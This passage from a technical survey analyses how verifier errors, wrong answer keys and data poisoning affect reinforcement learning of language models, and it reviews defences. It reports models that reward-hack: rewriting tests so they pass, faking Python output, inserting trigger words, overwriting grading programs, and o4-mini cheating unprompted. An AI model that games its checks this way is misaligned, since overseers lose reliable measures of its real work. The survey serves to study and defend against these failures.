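C is the average strength of the push from correctly labelled prompts, W is the same for mislabelled ones, and γ measures how much learning one prompt helps another. If γ is 0.5 and the two pushes are equally strong, the model can tolerate up to 33% of prompts being mislabelled. If C then falls to a fifth because the model has solved most of the correctly labelled prompts, the limit drops to 9%. This would explain the later lag, and it restates the fading-signal hypothesis. However, the theorem covers only the early phase, so applying it to the later lag is an extrapolation. The mislabelled prompts also fell behind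 without getting worse overall, and the model kept training on the same few hundred examples.

Wrong keys that the model never produces are safer, but the model learns nothing from the prompt because every answer gets the same reward. In the same study, the model's average score on six maths benchmarks was 44.5 when 10% of the keys were of this kind and 36.1 when 50% were.

Some models learn the wrong answer keys, while others mostly learn to reason better despite them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) corrupted up to 90% of the keys for Qwen and Llama models. Llama did worse on new maths problems once half the keys were wrong. Its training reward hardly changed with the amount of corruption, which suggests it was memorising the keys, right or wrong. Qwen models, which had seen more mathematics in pretraining, tolerated more corruption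 on maths but had the same trouble as Llama on unfamiliar graph problems.

The same study measured when each model's training reward came within 1% of its highest value, a practical sign of convergence. With correct keys and only eight training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached that point after 302 updates. It had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 by then and gained at most another 1.5 afterward. Llama-3.2-3B reached that point after 55 updates and had gained 10.8 points. A developer who keeps training past this point with doubtful keys therefore takes on the risk of errors in them for little further improvement.

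### Can random rewards improve a model?

Some experiments seem to show that the accuracy of the reward hardly matters. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on purely random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points with correct rewards. J is zero for random rewards, so the theory predicts no improvement on average.

The gains mostly did not appear in other models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and even the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations. The first is that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as working through a problem in code. The second is that the model had seen the test before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.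 The third is that the gains depend on the model's strength. Researchers who argue for this say that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains and that strong models of other families also improve. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and the question is still open.

Lv and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded a model for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at 70.2% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Its accuracy later declined because it kept re-examining its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining, and that wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding.

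If so, their result with 40% flips is weaker evidence of tolerance to noise than it appears. A model that can reach 70% without any information about which answers are right barely needs an accurate verifier to reach 72%. The result is therefore little guide to how noise affects a model late in RLVR, which has already used up these easy gains and can improve only by learning which answers are right.

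Random answer keys, unlike random rewards, made Qwen2.5-Math-7B less accurate than it was before training. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random whole numbers, accuracy fell by 6.7 to 27.8 points, depending on the benchmark. The likely reason is that most groups of 16 answers contained no match for the key and so had no effect, but an answer that did match was almost certainly wrong and, as the only one accepted in its group, received an advantage of +3.87.

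### Verifiers make more mistakes on stronger models

The calculations so far assume that the verifier's error rates stay the same as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of verifiers that judge an answer without seeing an answer key. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. Even if that verifier accepted every right answer, J would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. If it rejected more than 17% of the stronger model's right answers, J would be negative and training would make the model worse.

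Stronger models probably make mistakes that are harder to spot. The same study found that the verifier rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter. As a model masters the easy problems, the ones it can still learn from are increasingly the hard ones, where the verifier is least reliable.

A verifier's overall accuracy can hide this decline. If a model is right 99% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 99% accurate, but its J is zero and the model can learn nothing from it. Developers therefore need to measure the two error rates separately, on recent answers from the model they are training.

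The study compared different models rather than following one through reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that a verifier gets worse during a run. Gupta and Joshi do report one case from training, in which a model that scored individual reasoning steps became less accurate as the policy changed. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with other language models as verifiers. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's final score was 86.9, close to the clean result. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's score peaked at 70.4 after only 39 updates and then fell to 65.2, even as the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. A policy that had learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes could produce that pattern, which random error normally would not.

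## When does a model learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes?

In reinforcement learning, the policy is trained on its own outputs, so a trick that fools the verifier can start as a rare accident and end up in almost every answer. Each reward makes the trick more common, which leads to more rewards. By contrast, the influence of an attacker who plants 250 documents in a corpus is limited to those documents.

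If one answer in a thousand contains such a trick and each update uses 256 answers, only about 23% of updates include the trick. If the rewards raise its frequency to 1%, a typical update includes two or three examples, and at 10% it includes about 26.

GRPO reinforces an answer that exploits a verifier's mistake most strongly when it is the only answer in its group that the verifier accepts, and not at all when the verifier accepts every answer. Such answers therefore get the most reinforcement on problems the model can't yet solve.

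### One word that destroys a skill

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) planted mistakes in an otherwise perfect verifier. Models trained for 500 steps on fresh problems that involved adding and subtracting decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and in others it accepted wrong answers close to the right one. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

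| Verifier | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 86.2% |
| No mistakes | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| Accepts anything within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% |

When the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", the model opened its answer with it and then worked through the sum as usual. Once nearly every answer contained the word, the verifier accepted nearly everything, the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. The model could still solve 90% of the problems within 16 attempts, so it had kept its skill. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code and a made-up output instead of doing the arithmetic. Models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same plateau and collapse.

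Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

The trick also did less damage when the verifier accepted it less often. When the verifier accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, a measure explained below. But that measure uses only the true rewards, so it does not depend on how often the verifier accepts the word.

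A more likely reason is that a model that has learned the arithmetic earns more reward by solving the problems than by using the trick. It is rewarded on about 90% of problems, far more often than with a trick that works half the time and slightly more often than with one that works 80% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models were right only about 20% of the time at the start, when even the 50% trick earned more reward than trying to solve the problems. They must have learned the arithmetic before the trick became common.

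### Which mistakes take hold?

Conditional advantage measures whether a trick tends to appear in good answers or bad ones. To calculate it, Egashira and colleagues scored the starting model's answers with a perfect verifier and averaged the advantages of the answers that contained the trick. A positive value means that those answers were better than average. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

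| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompanied right answers spread with those answers, even when the phrases were rare at first, and training then plateaued. Among the phrases that accompanied wrong answers, "Let me verify" was uncommon and died out as the model learned arithmetic, so it did almost no harm. "Reason step by" was common because it came from the prompt's instructions, and the model ended up repeating those instructions without ever giving an answer.

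Starting frequency matters because plain reinforcement learning favours whatever is already common. In Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, there is a formula for two answers to the same prompt that the verifier always accepts. If the policy gives them with probabilities a and b, and the verifier accepts a share V of all its answers, then log(a/b) grows at a rate proportional to

(a − b) × (1 − V).

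The gap between the more common answer and the rarer one widens, so a trick that starts out rarer than the right answer falls further behind it unless something else makes the trick more likely. The formula assumes separate weights for each prompt, which a language model does not have.

A trick cannot spread if the model never tries it. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" during training learned as if the verifier were perfect. The phrase experiment did not cover very rare tricks, because every phrase appeared in at least 5% of the starting model's answers. It also used only one run per phrase.

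### When does correctness fall while reward rises?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out the general condition. Let p now be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. They call a wrong answer that the verifier accepts a hack. If there are no false negatives, the share of all answers that are right is p(1 − q). This falls while the reward rises whenever

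p × dq/dt > (1 − q) × dp/dt.

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%.

To find out when q grows, they compared the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each kind of answer more likely. Call these directions g for right answers, h for hacks and n for rejected answers. Then

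d/dt log(q/(1 − q)) = p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q × |h − g|²].

The first term in the brackets is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over right answers. It can also be negative, and then learning the task makes hacks less common. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so it adds more to the spread of hacks when they are already common.

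The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the verifier accepts half of all answers. It goes to zero as acceptance approaches 100%, because almost nothing is rejected and the model has little to learn from. This counts against a simple claim that models are most vulnerable late in training.

Moya and colleagues analysed plain gradient ascent. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a very large group. This leaves a factor of √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks more slowly than p(1 − p). For groups of 16, the average can be calculated directly. The table shows each factor as a percentage of its value at 50% acceptance, for a single prompt and with the term in brackets held fixed.

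| Acceptance rate | No normalisation | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 36% | 60% | 53% |
| 99% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 6% | 0.8% |

Normalisation therefore softens the slowdown but does not reverse it.

However, a model can stop improving at the honest task long before the verifier accepts all its answers. If it stops at 60% acceptance, p(1 − p) is still at 96% of its maximum. Any further rise in reward must then come from hacks, because correct answers are no longer becoming more common. On this account, the risk of learning hacks is greatest when a model has stopped improving at the task but still often fails.

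False negatives, which the analysis leaves out, could also make the risk of exploitation persist. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, a model that solves every problem still loses a tenth of its rewards, which it could recover by using a trick that the verifier always accepts. In a large group of answers, a rare trick of this kind would have an average advantage of about +0.33, while a right answer without the trick would average zero.

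### Mistakes shared across prompts

A trick can also spread from one prompt to another, because the same weights produce the answers to both. Li and colleagues studied this in a transformer with only about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. Each of the 64 prompts was a single-digit multiplication problem, and the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every prompt, and in others several prompts or all 64 shared the same one. The verifier's error rate was the same in every run.

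When a prompt accepts the shared wrong answer, that answer gets an advantage of 1 − V before normalisation, where V is again the acceptance rate. When a prompt rejects it, it gets −V. If a fraction u of the prompts accept the answer, and the model gives it equally often on all of them, the average push is

u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

The mistake spreads while u is greater than V and shrinks once V exceeds u. For example, a mistake that works on half the prompts should spread until the model passes half of its checks, and then decline. Improvement therefore protects the model against narrow mistakes, but not against a mistake that works everywhere, because V can never exceed 100%.

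In Li and colleagues' experiments using GRPO with groups of eight, wrong answers that the verifier accepted initially made up about 13% of all accepted answers. This share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on every prompt. It began to rise instead of fall when the same wrong answer worked on about 27% of prompts. When every prompt had its own copy of the network, so that learning on one prompt could not affect another, the number of prompts sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

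The formula only roughly predicts where a run ends up. It assumes the same acceptance rate on every prompt and covers only one of the ways prompts affect each other. In ten otherwise identical runs with the Adam optimiser and a mistake that worked on every prompt, hacks made up from 2% to 56% of accepted answers at the end.

The theory may still explain why some verifiers that accept wrong answers do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete unit tests passed some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward, but the wrong programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Li and colleagues suggest that those mistakes were specific to each problem, while a trick such as rewriting the test file works on every problem. They have not tested this on a real language model. In their small model, removing mistakes that all the prompts shared left accuracy up to 38 points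 higher than removing the same number of scattered mistakes.

### Exploits inherited from fine-tuning

Earlier training can make a model use an exploit often enough for later training to reinforce it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models two files, one containing an arithmetic puzzle and the other a test that checked the solution. A model could solve the puzzle, change the target number to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passed.

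Only two of the eight models trained on this task with reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat. The researchers then prepared models with supervised fine-tuning on 15,599 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, though nobody had asked it to.

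After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, cheating rose within 100 steps in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Both eventually cheated in 80–90% of their training answers, and their honest performance fell. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data and repeated the process, cheating stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after the same preparation.

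The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. Cheating also increased on new tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it.

Khalifa and colleagues also fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them examples of cheating. With more of these examples, all three small models tested began cheating earlier. They conclude that the share of bad examples matters, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number does. But because the size of the dataset was fixed, the number and the share rose together, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

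In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% after seeing 100 cheats among 2,000 examples, but in the other it stayed below 20% after seeing nearly twice as many cheats among 15,599 examples. This suggests that the cheating rate depends on the share of cheats in the training data, although the larger dataset also meant more fine-tuning overall.

Here, as with the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining, the harm appeared late in the pipeline but came from an earlier stage. The reinforcement learning stage had a loophole in its verifier but no bad data of its own. For most of the models, the loophole did no harm until fine-tuning taught them to exploit it.

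### How late does exploitation begin?

The clearest dates for the start of exploitation come from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as judge and added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Because they recorded the judge's score with and without the bonus, they could see when the two diverged. They dated the start to the step when the gap was large and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

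The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
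| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The policy never exploited the bonus for blessing phrases on instruction-following tasks or the bonus for format on health questions. It picked up features sooner when they were correlated with success, which agrees with the results on conditional advantage. There were only six runs, so this pattern is suggestive.

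The two exploits that began last also did the most harm. On a health benchmark, the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, up from 42.8 before training. The models rewarded for particular words, blessing phrases and self-praise scored 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1, respectively. Self-praise was correlated with failure from the start, so learning it meant moving away from good answers. That probably explains the harm, rather than how late the self-praise began.

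In two other experiments, nobody had deliberately biased the verifiers, and the models began exploiting them later in training. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked a model to find a rule that explained why some trains go east and others west. The verifier checked only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly. Partway through training, the model began to list the trains one by one instead of finding a rule, and the gap between its reward and its score on a stricter check kept widening. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small verifier fine-tuned to mark maths answers did well on a fixed set of answers. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to fool it, accuracy dropped and training eventually collapsed. The same verifier without the fine-tuning did not cause this instability.

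The table lists these cases. The step numbers for the trains, the maths verifier and the empty answers come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Source | What the verifier wrongly accepted | Timing | The model's true skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Sums close to the right value | Nearly all wrong answers accepted by about step 50 | Began near 20%, ended at 51–69% instead of 86–94% |
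| Khalifa and colleagues | Rewritten tests, after fine-tuning on some cheats | Within 100 steps | Fell as cheating spread |
| Gupta and Joshi | Mostly empty answers | Locked in within about 170 steps, in 5 of 10 runs | Collapsed |
| Helff and colleagues | Lists of trains | About step 250 | Stopped improving |
| *From Accuracy to Robustness* | Answers that fooled a fine-tuned verifier | About step 450 | Fell, then collapsed |
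| Wang and colleagues | Planted features | Steps 68 to 478 | Ended below training without a bonus |

These step numbers are hard to compare because the runs differed in model, task, batch size and learning rate. A model at step 450 of one run may have learned less than a model at step 50 of another.

A trick can also appear late because it started out rare, even if the model was just as vulnerable earlier. If a trick's frequency grows by a constant 3% per step, it takes about 78 steps to go from 1% of answers to 10%, but about 234 steps to get there from 0.01%. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the bonus was available from the first step, so the late dates may largely reflect how long the policy took to find the feature and start using it often.

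Evidence is mixed on whether a model that has already learned more is less vulnerable to a verifier's mistakes. In Egashira and colleagues' near-miss experiment, exploitation was almost complete a tenth of the way through the run, before the model could learn the task properly, and this stopped further learning. But when they started from a more advanced, instruction-tuned model, the outcome was worse, and accepting near misses usually caused a decline rather than a plateau. They suggest that this model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses created little pressure to improve.

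Some of Khalifa and colleagues' models started cheating after their honest performance levelled off, as the late-vulnerability hypothesis predicts. Others gave up correct solutions they had already learned. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could overwrite the program that graded them. The models' first attempts failed and they returned to honest work, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest rewards were scarce.

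Problem difficulty may matter more than the stage of training. When Helff and colleagues tested finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025, they found 458 shortcuts in the harder half of the problems and 40 in the easier half. A model that has mastered the easy problems in its training run is still at an early stage of learning the hard ones, where a shortcut can increase its reward.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model near convergence is easier to corrupt in this way. Such a test would open the same loophole at several points in training and give the model the same number of steps to exploit it each time.

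### Rubric judges and the fading of honest gains

The best evidence that mistakes come to dominate over time is from open-ended tasks. For these tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model judges which criteria each answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they asked three more capable models whether the policy deserved the credit it had just begun to receive for particular criteria. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

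| Judge | Subject | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

When trained with the weak judge, the medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test of health answers, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its improvement, though its training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end of training. Wrong credits rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions with the weak judge.

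The kinds of mistake the verifier made hardly changed during training. A common one was to give credit for a criterion that asked for two things when the answer contained only one. The policy seems to have triggered the same errors more often rather than finding new ones.

This resembles the fading clean signal in supervised training. Suppose 61 of 100 new credits are deserved and 39 are not. If the deserved credits later fall to 21 and the others stay at 39, the undeserved share rises to 65%, even though the judge makes no more mistakes per check. Mahmoud and colleagues did not design these runs to test timing, and the policy may also have become better at triggering the judge's errors. But the runs with the strong judge also fit the first explanation, a drop in deserved credits, because honest progress continued there and the undeserved share did not rise.

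## What protects the last part of training?

To protect the last part of training, developers can lower the learning rate, clip gradients or train on clean data afterwards. They can also stop before the model learns the bad examples, remove those examples, reduce their effect on the model, or compare the feedback with a more reliable source.

### Stopping early

Stopping training early helps when a model learns its good examples before its bad ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained image classifiers that first fit the correct labels and later memorised the wrong ones.

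Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, found a similar gap in an older text model. They added 50 poisoned samples to about 67,000 training examples so that a sentiment classifier would call a negative sentence positive if it mentioned a certain film title. Accuracy on ordinary text rose quickly and levelled off, while the attack success rate climbed slowly. Stopping sooner than usual therefore gave moderate protection but lost some accuracy. It is hard to know when to stop, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and the poison lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

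In Yang and colleagues' study of altered pictures, shorter training also reduced the harm without removing it. The attack succeeded 25% of the time after 40 passes through the data and 45% after 200. Accuracy was 92.5% after 40 passes and 95.0% after 200.

A developer can use clean test data to detect an attack that ruins a model's overall accuracy. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) altered every picture in a training set of small photographs from ten classes, then trained a network on them. One attack reduced the network's accuracy to 8.15% after 100 passes through the data, which is worse than guessing. But the network had scored 57.3% after eight passes, so a developer who kept the best checkpoint would have avoided much of the harm.

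This defence fails when the model learns the poison quickly. Across 25 kinds of poison, the faster the training loss fell, the lower the best accuracy the network reached. With the most effective poison, no checkpoint scored above 24.5%.

The same limit applies to reinforcement learning. Stopping early would have helped the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge, because its performance peaked well before training ended. It would not have helped in Egashira and colleagues' near-miss experiment, where the exploit came to dominate before the model had learned the task, so no earlier checkpoint had the missing skill. Stopping a pretraining run halfway is also a poor defence, since it discards half the clean text and an attacker could compensate by planting twice as many documents.

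### Filtering by loss or gradient

Late in training, most clean examples have a low loss, so those with a high loss stand out. Some of these are wrong, but others are rare or hard. Suppose 1% of 10,000 examples are wrong, and 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the clean ones have a high loss. A filter that drops every high-loss example removes 90 wrong examples and 495 clean ones. If only 0.1% of the examples are wrong, it removes about 55 clean examples for each wrong one. The clean examples it removes are also the ones the model can still learn the most from.

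A loss filter also misses poison that the model has already learned. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, many of the flipped preference pairs ended up with a low loss.

Using a separate language model to find suspicious text did not work much better. Wallace and colleagues ranked 6,970 training examples by how unpredictable GPT-2 found them. They inspected the top 9% and found only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, partly because complicated but genuine sentences also ranked high. When they used the trigger to search for training examples that resembled the misclassified sentences, they found 42 of the 50, but had to inspect 1,555 examples.

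Yang and colleagues found that the most effective poisoned pictures did not have the highest loss, so their filter, EPIC, uses gradients instead. Every few passes, it selects representative pictures from each class so that every picture's gradient is close to that of some representative. It then assigns each picture to its nearest representative and drops any representative with no other pictures assigned to it. Effective poisons tend to end up alone because their gradients move away from those of their own class, each along a different path.

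The table shows the results after 200 passes when the attacker had altered 1% of the pictures. The percentages for EPIC are the share of pictures used as representatives.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 95.0% |
| Spectral signatures, an older outlier filter | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering, another older filter | 11% | 90.9% |
| DP-SGD (clipped and noisy gradients) | 2% | 80.7% |
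| EPIC, 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| EPIC, 20% | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% |

The filter stopped almost every attack but reduced accuracy by 2 to 8 points, probably because some rare clean pictures also have isolated gradients. Against a backdoor with a hidden trigger, it lowered the attack success rate from 79% to 12%. It has to start early, after 10 to 30 passes, to remove the poisons before the network learns the attack, so it can't repair a model at the end of training.

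An attacker could defeat the filter by making poisons whose gradients cluster together. Yang and colleagues considered this too difficult with altered pictures, but it may be easier with text. For example, 250 documents with the same trigger and the same kind of response might cluster without special effort.

### Robust losses for preference labels

A robust loss keeps all the data but limits how much a badly fitted preference pair can influence training. Let p be the probability the model gives to the answer the label favours. The ordinary loss, −log p, has a gradient of size 1 − p with respect to the margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers. If the loss is 1 − p instead, the gradient has size p(1 − p), which is small when the model strongly disagrees with the label.

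| Probability of the favoured answer | Push with the ordinary loss | Push with the bounded loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the earlier example, where 1% of labels were flipped, those labels eventually supplied half of the total push. With the bounded loss, their share stays at 1% because a correct label and a flipped one on the same kind of pair always push equally hard.

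But the bounded loss also reduces the influence of correct labels on pairs the model gets badly wrong, such as exceptions to a general rule. It treats genuine disagreement between annotators as error, too. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer, the model's predicted probability for that answer settles at 60% under the ordinary loss, while the bounded loss keeps pushing it towards 100%.

The bounded loss protects better against flipped labels that arrive late than against those present from the start. DPO begins with p at 50% for every pair, and at that value the bounded loss still has half the strength of the ordinary one. The model can therefore learn flipped labels tied to a trigger before it has learned to assign them a low p.

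A different approach corrects for a known rate of random flips. If a fraction e of labels are flipped, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × loss with the given label − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e).

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. With 10% of labels flipped, it weights the loss on the recorded label by 1.125 and the loss on the opposite label by −0.125. The correction doesn't limit how hard a single flipped label can push the model, and it slightly raises the maximum. It relies on mistakes cancelling out over many pairs, and they don't cancel out if an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

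Other methods protect the reward model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) describes one that gives less weight to a few outlying labels and another that uses several reward models to estimate uncertainty. Such methods can fail when errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which noise that depended on features of the compared options significantly weakened a leading robust method in some settings. In those settings, a method with no explicit protection against noise often did better.

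### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Developers can correct a verifier's rewards in a similar way. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so Youden's J is 0.7. The corrected reward is

(reward − false-positive rate) / J,

which is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong answers exactly 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

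GRPO would cancel this correction when it normalises the rewards within each group. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either estimate what the standard deviation would have been without errors or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

The correction just divides every advantage by J when training uses Dr. GRPO and a single pair of error rates. Egashira and colleagues say that a similar method effectively changes the learning rate. The correction can still help when training penalises moving away from the starting model, because it restores the balance between the reward and that penalty. It can't reverse an average update that points the wrong way.

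El Mansouri and colleagues first tested this by adding random errors to rewards that were correct. The first three rows of the table show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and the last row shows accuracy on MATH, a harder set.

| Model | False positives, false negatives | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
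| Qwen3-0.6B | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30%, 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

The correction usually recovered only part of the loss. The Llama model did better with corrected errors than with no errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that this is due to a side effect that improves generalisation. Gupta and Joshi list this study among those whose central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge, so chance might also explain the Llama result.

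With real reward models, the gains reached 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in programming. The researchers estimated the error rates beforehand on 20% of the training problems, using correct answers and altered versions of them. Altered answers may not resemble the policy's own mistakes, and the rates can change during training. The verifier described earlier rejected fewer wrong answers as models got stronger. Even if it had no false negatives, a correction based on its first error rate would multiply advantages by 1.5 when 5.9 was needed.

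Gupta and Joshi describe another method that needs only the false-negative rate. It sends about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model and updates its estimate of that rate during training. When the checker rejected right answers because of their format, the method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

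This method fails when the answer keys are wrong. It was one of the modified algorithms that did little better than ordinary GRPO in Zhu and Kang's tests, even though they gave it the true error rate. On the database questions with human errors, models trained with it were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on corrected examples. Knowing the average error rate doesn't help because the errors are concentrated on particular questions. Of the remedies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only rechecking the answer keys worked.

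More computing power does not seem to make up for inaccurate feedback. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models with random verifier errors and increased the number of answers per prompt. The errors still lowered accuracy, even with much more computation.

### Using a trusted verifier sparingly

Developers may not be able to run their most reliable verifier on every answer, but they can use it where mistakes are most likely. TinyV, for example, consults a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, it added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. This approach suits models close to convergence. In the earlier example of a model that is right 99% of the time, the verifier rejects only about 3% of answers, but two thirds of those rejected answers are correct. However, checking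 rejections doesn't catch wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Egashira and colleagues tested a defence against these plateaus by alternating their flawed verifier with an exact one. When they used the exact verifier on every tenth training step, the model's progress was delayed but no longer plateaued. The model still learned the trick, so the flawed verifier soon accepted every answer and the steps that used it had no effect. After that, the model learned only from the steps that used the exact verifier, and its answers contained both the trick and correct reasoning.

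The collapse caused by the word "python" was harder to prevent. An exact check every ten steps only slowed it, and preventing it required a check every two steps. Between checks, the flawed verifier rewarded behaviour that conflicted with solving the problem. Egashira and colleagues spaced the checks evenly, so they did not test whether a fixed number of checks would help more early or late in training.

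### Why the training record isn't enough

Moya and colleagues proved that developers can't, in general, detect exploitation from the data that training already produces, even with a complete record of the prompts, answers, verifier decisions, weights and gradients. For simplicity, they assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer.

The proof compares a case where every answer the verifier accepts is right with one where some accepted answers are hacks. The rewards are the same in both, so the updates and the probabilities of all future answers are also the same. An alarm based only on this record will therefore go off just as often without hacks as with them.

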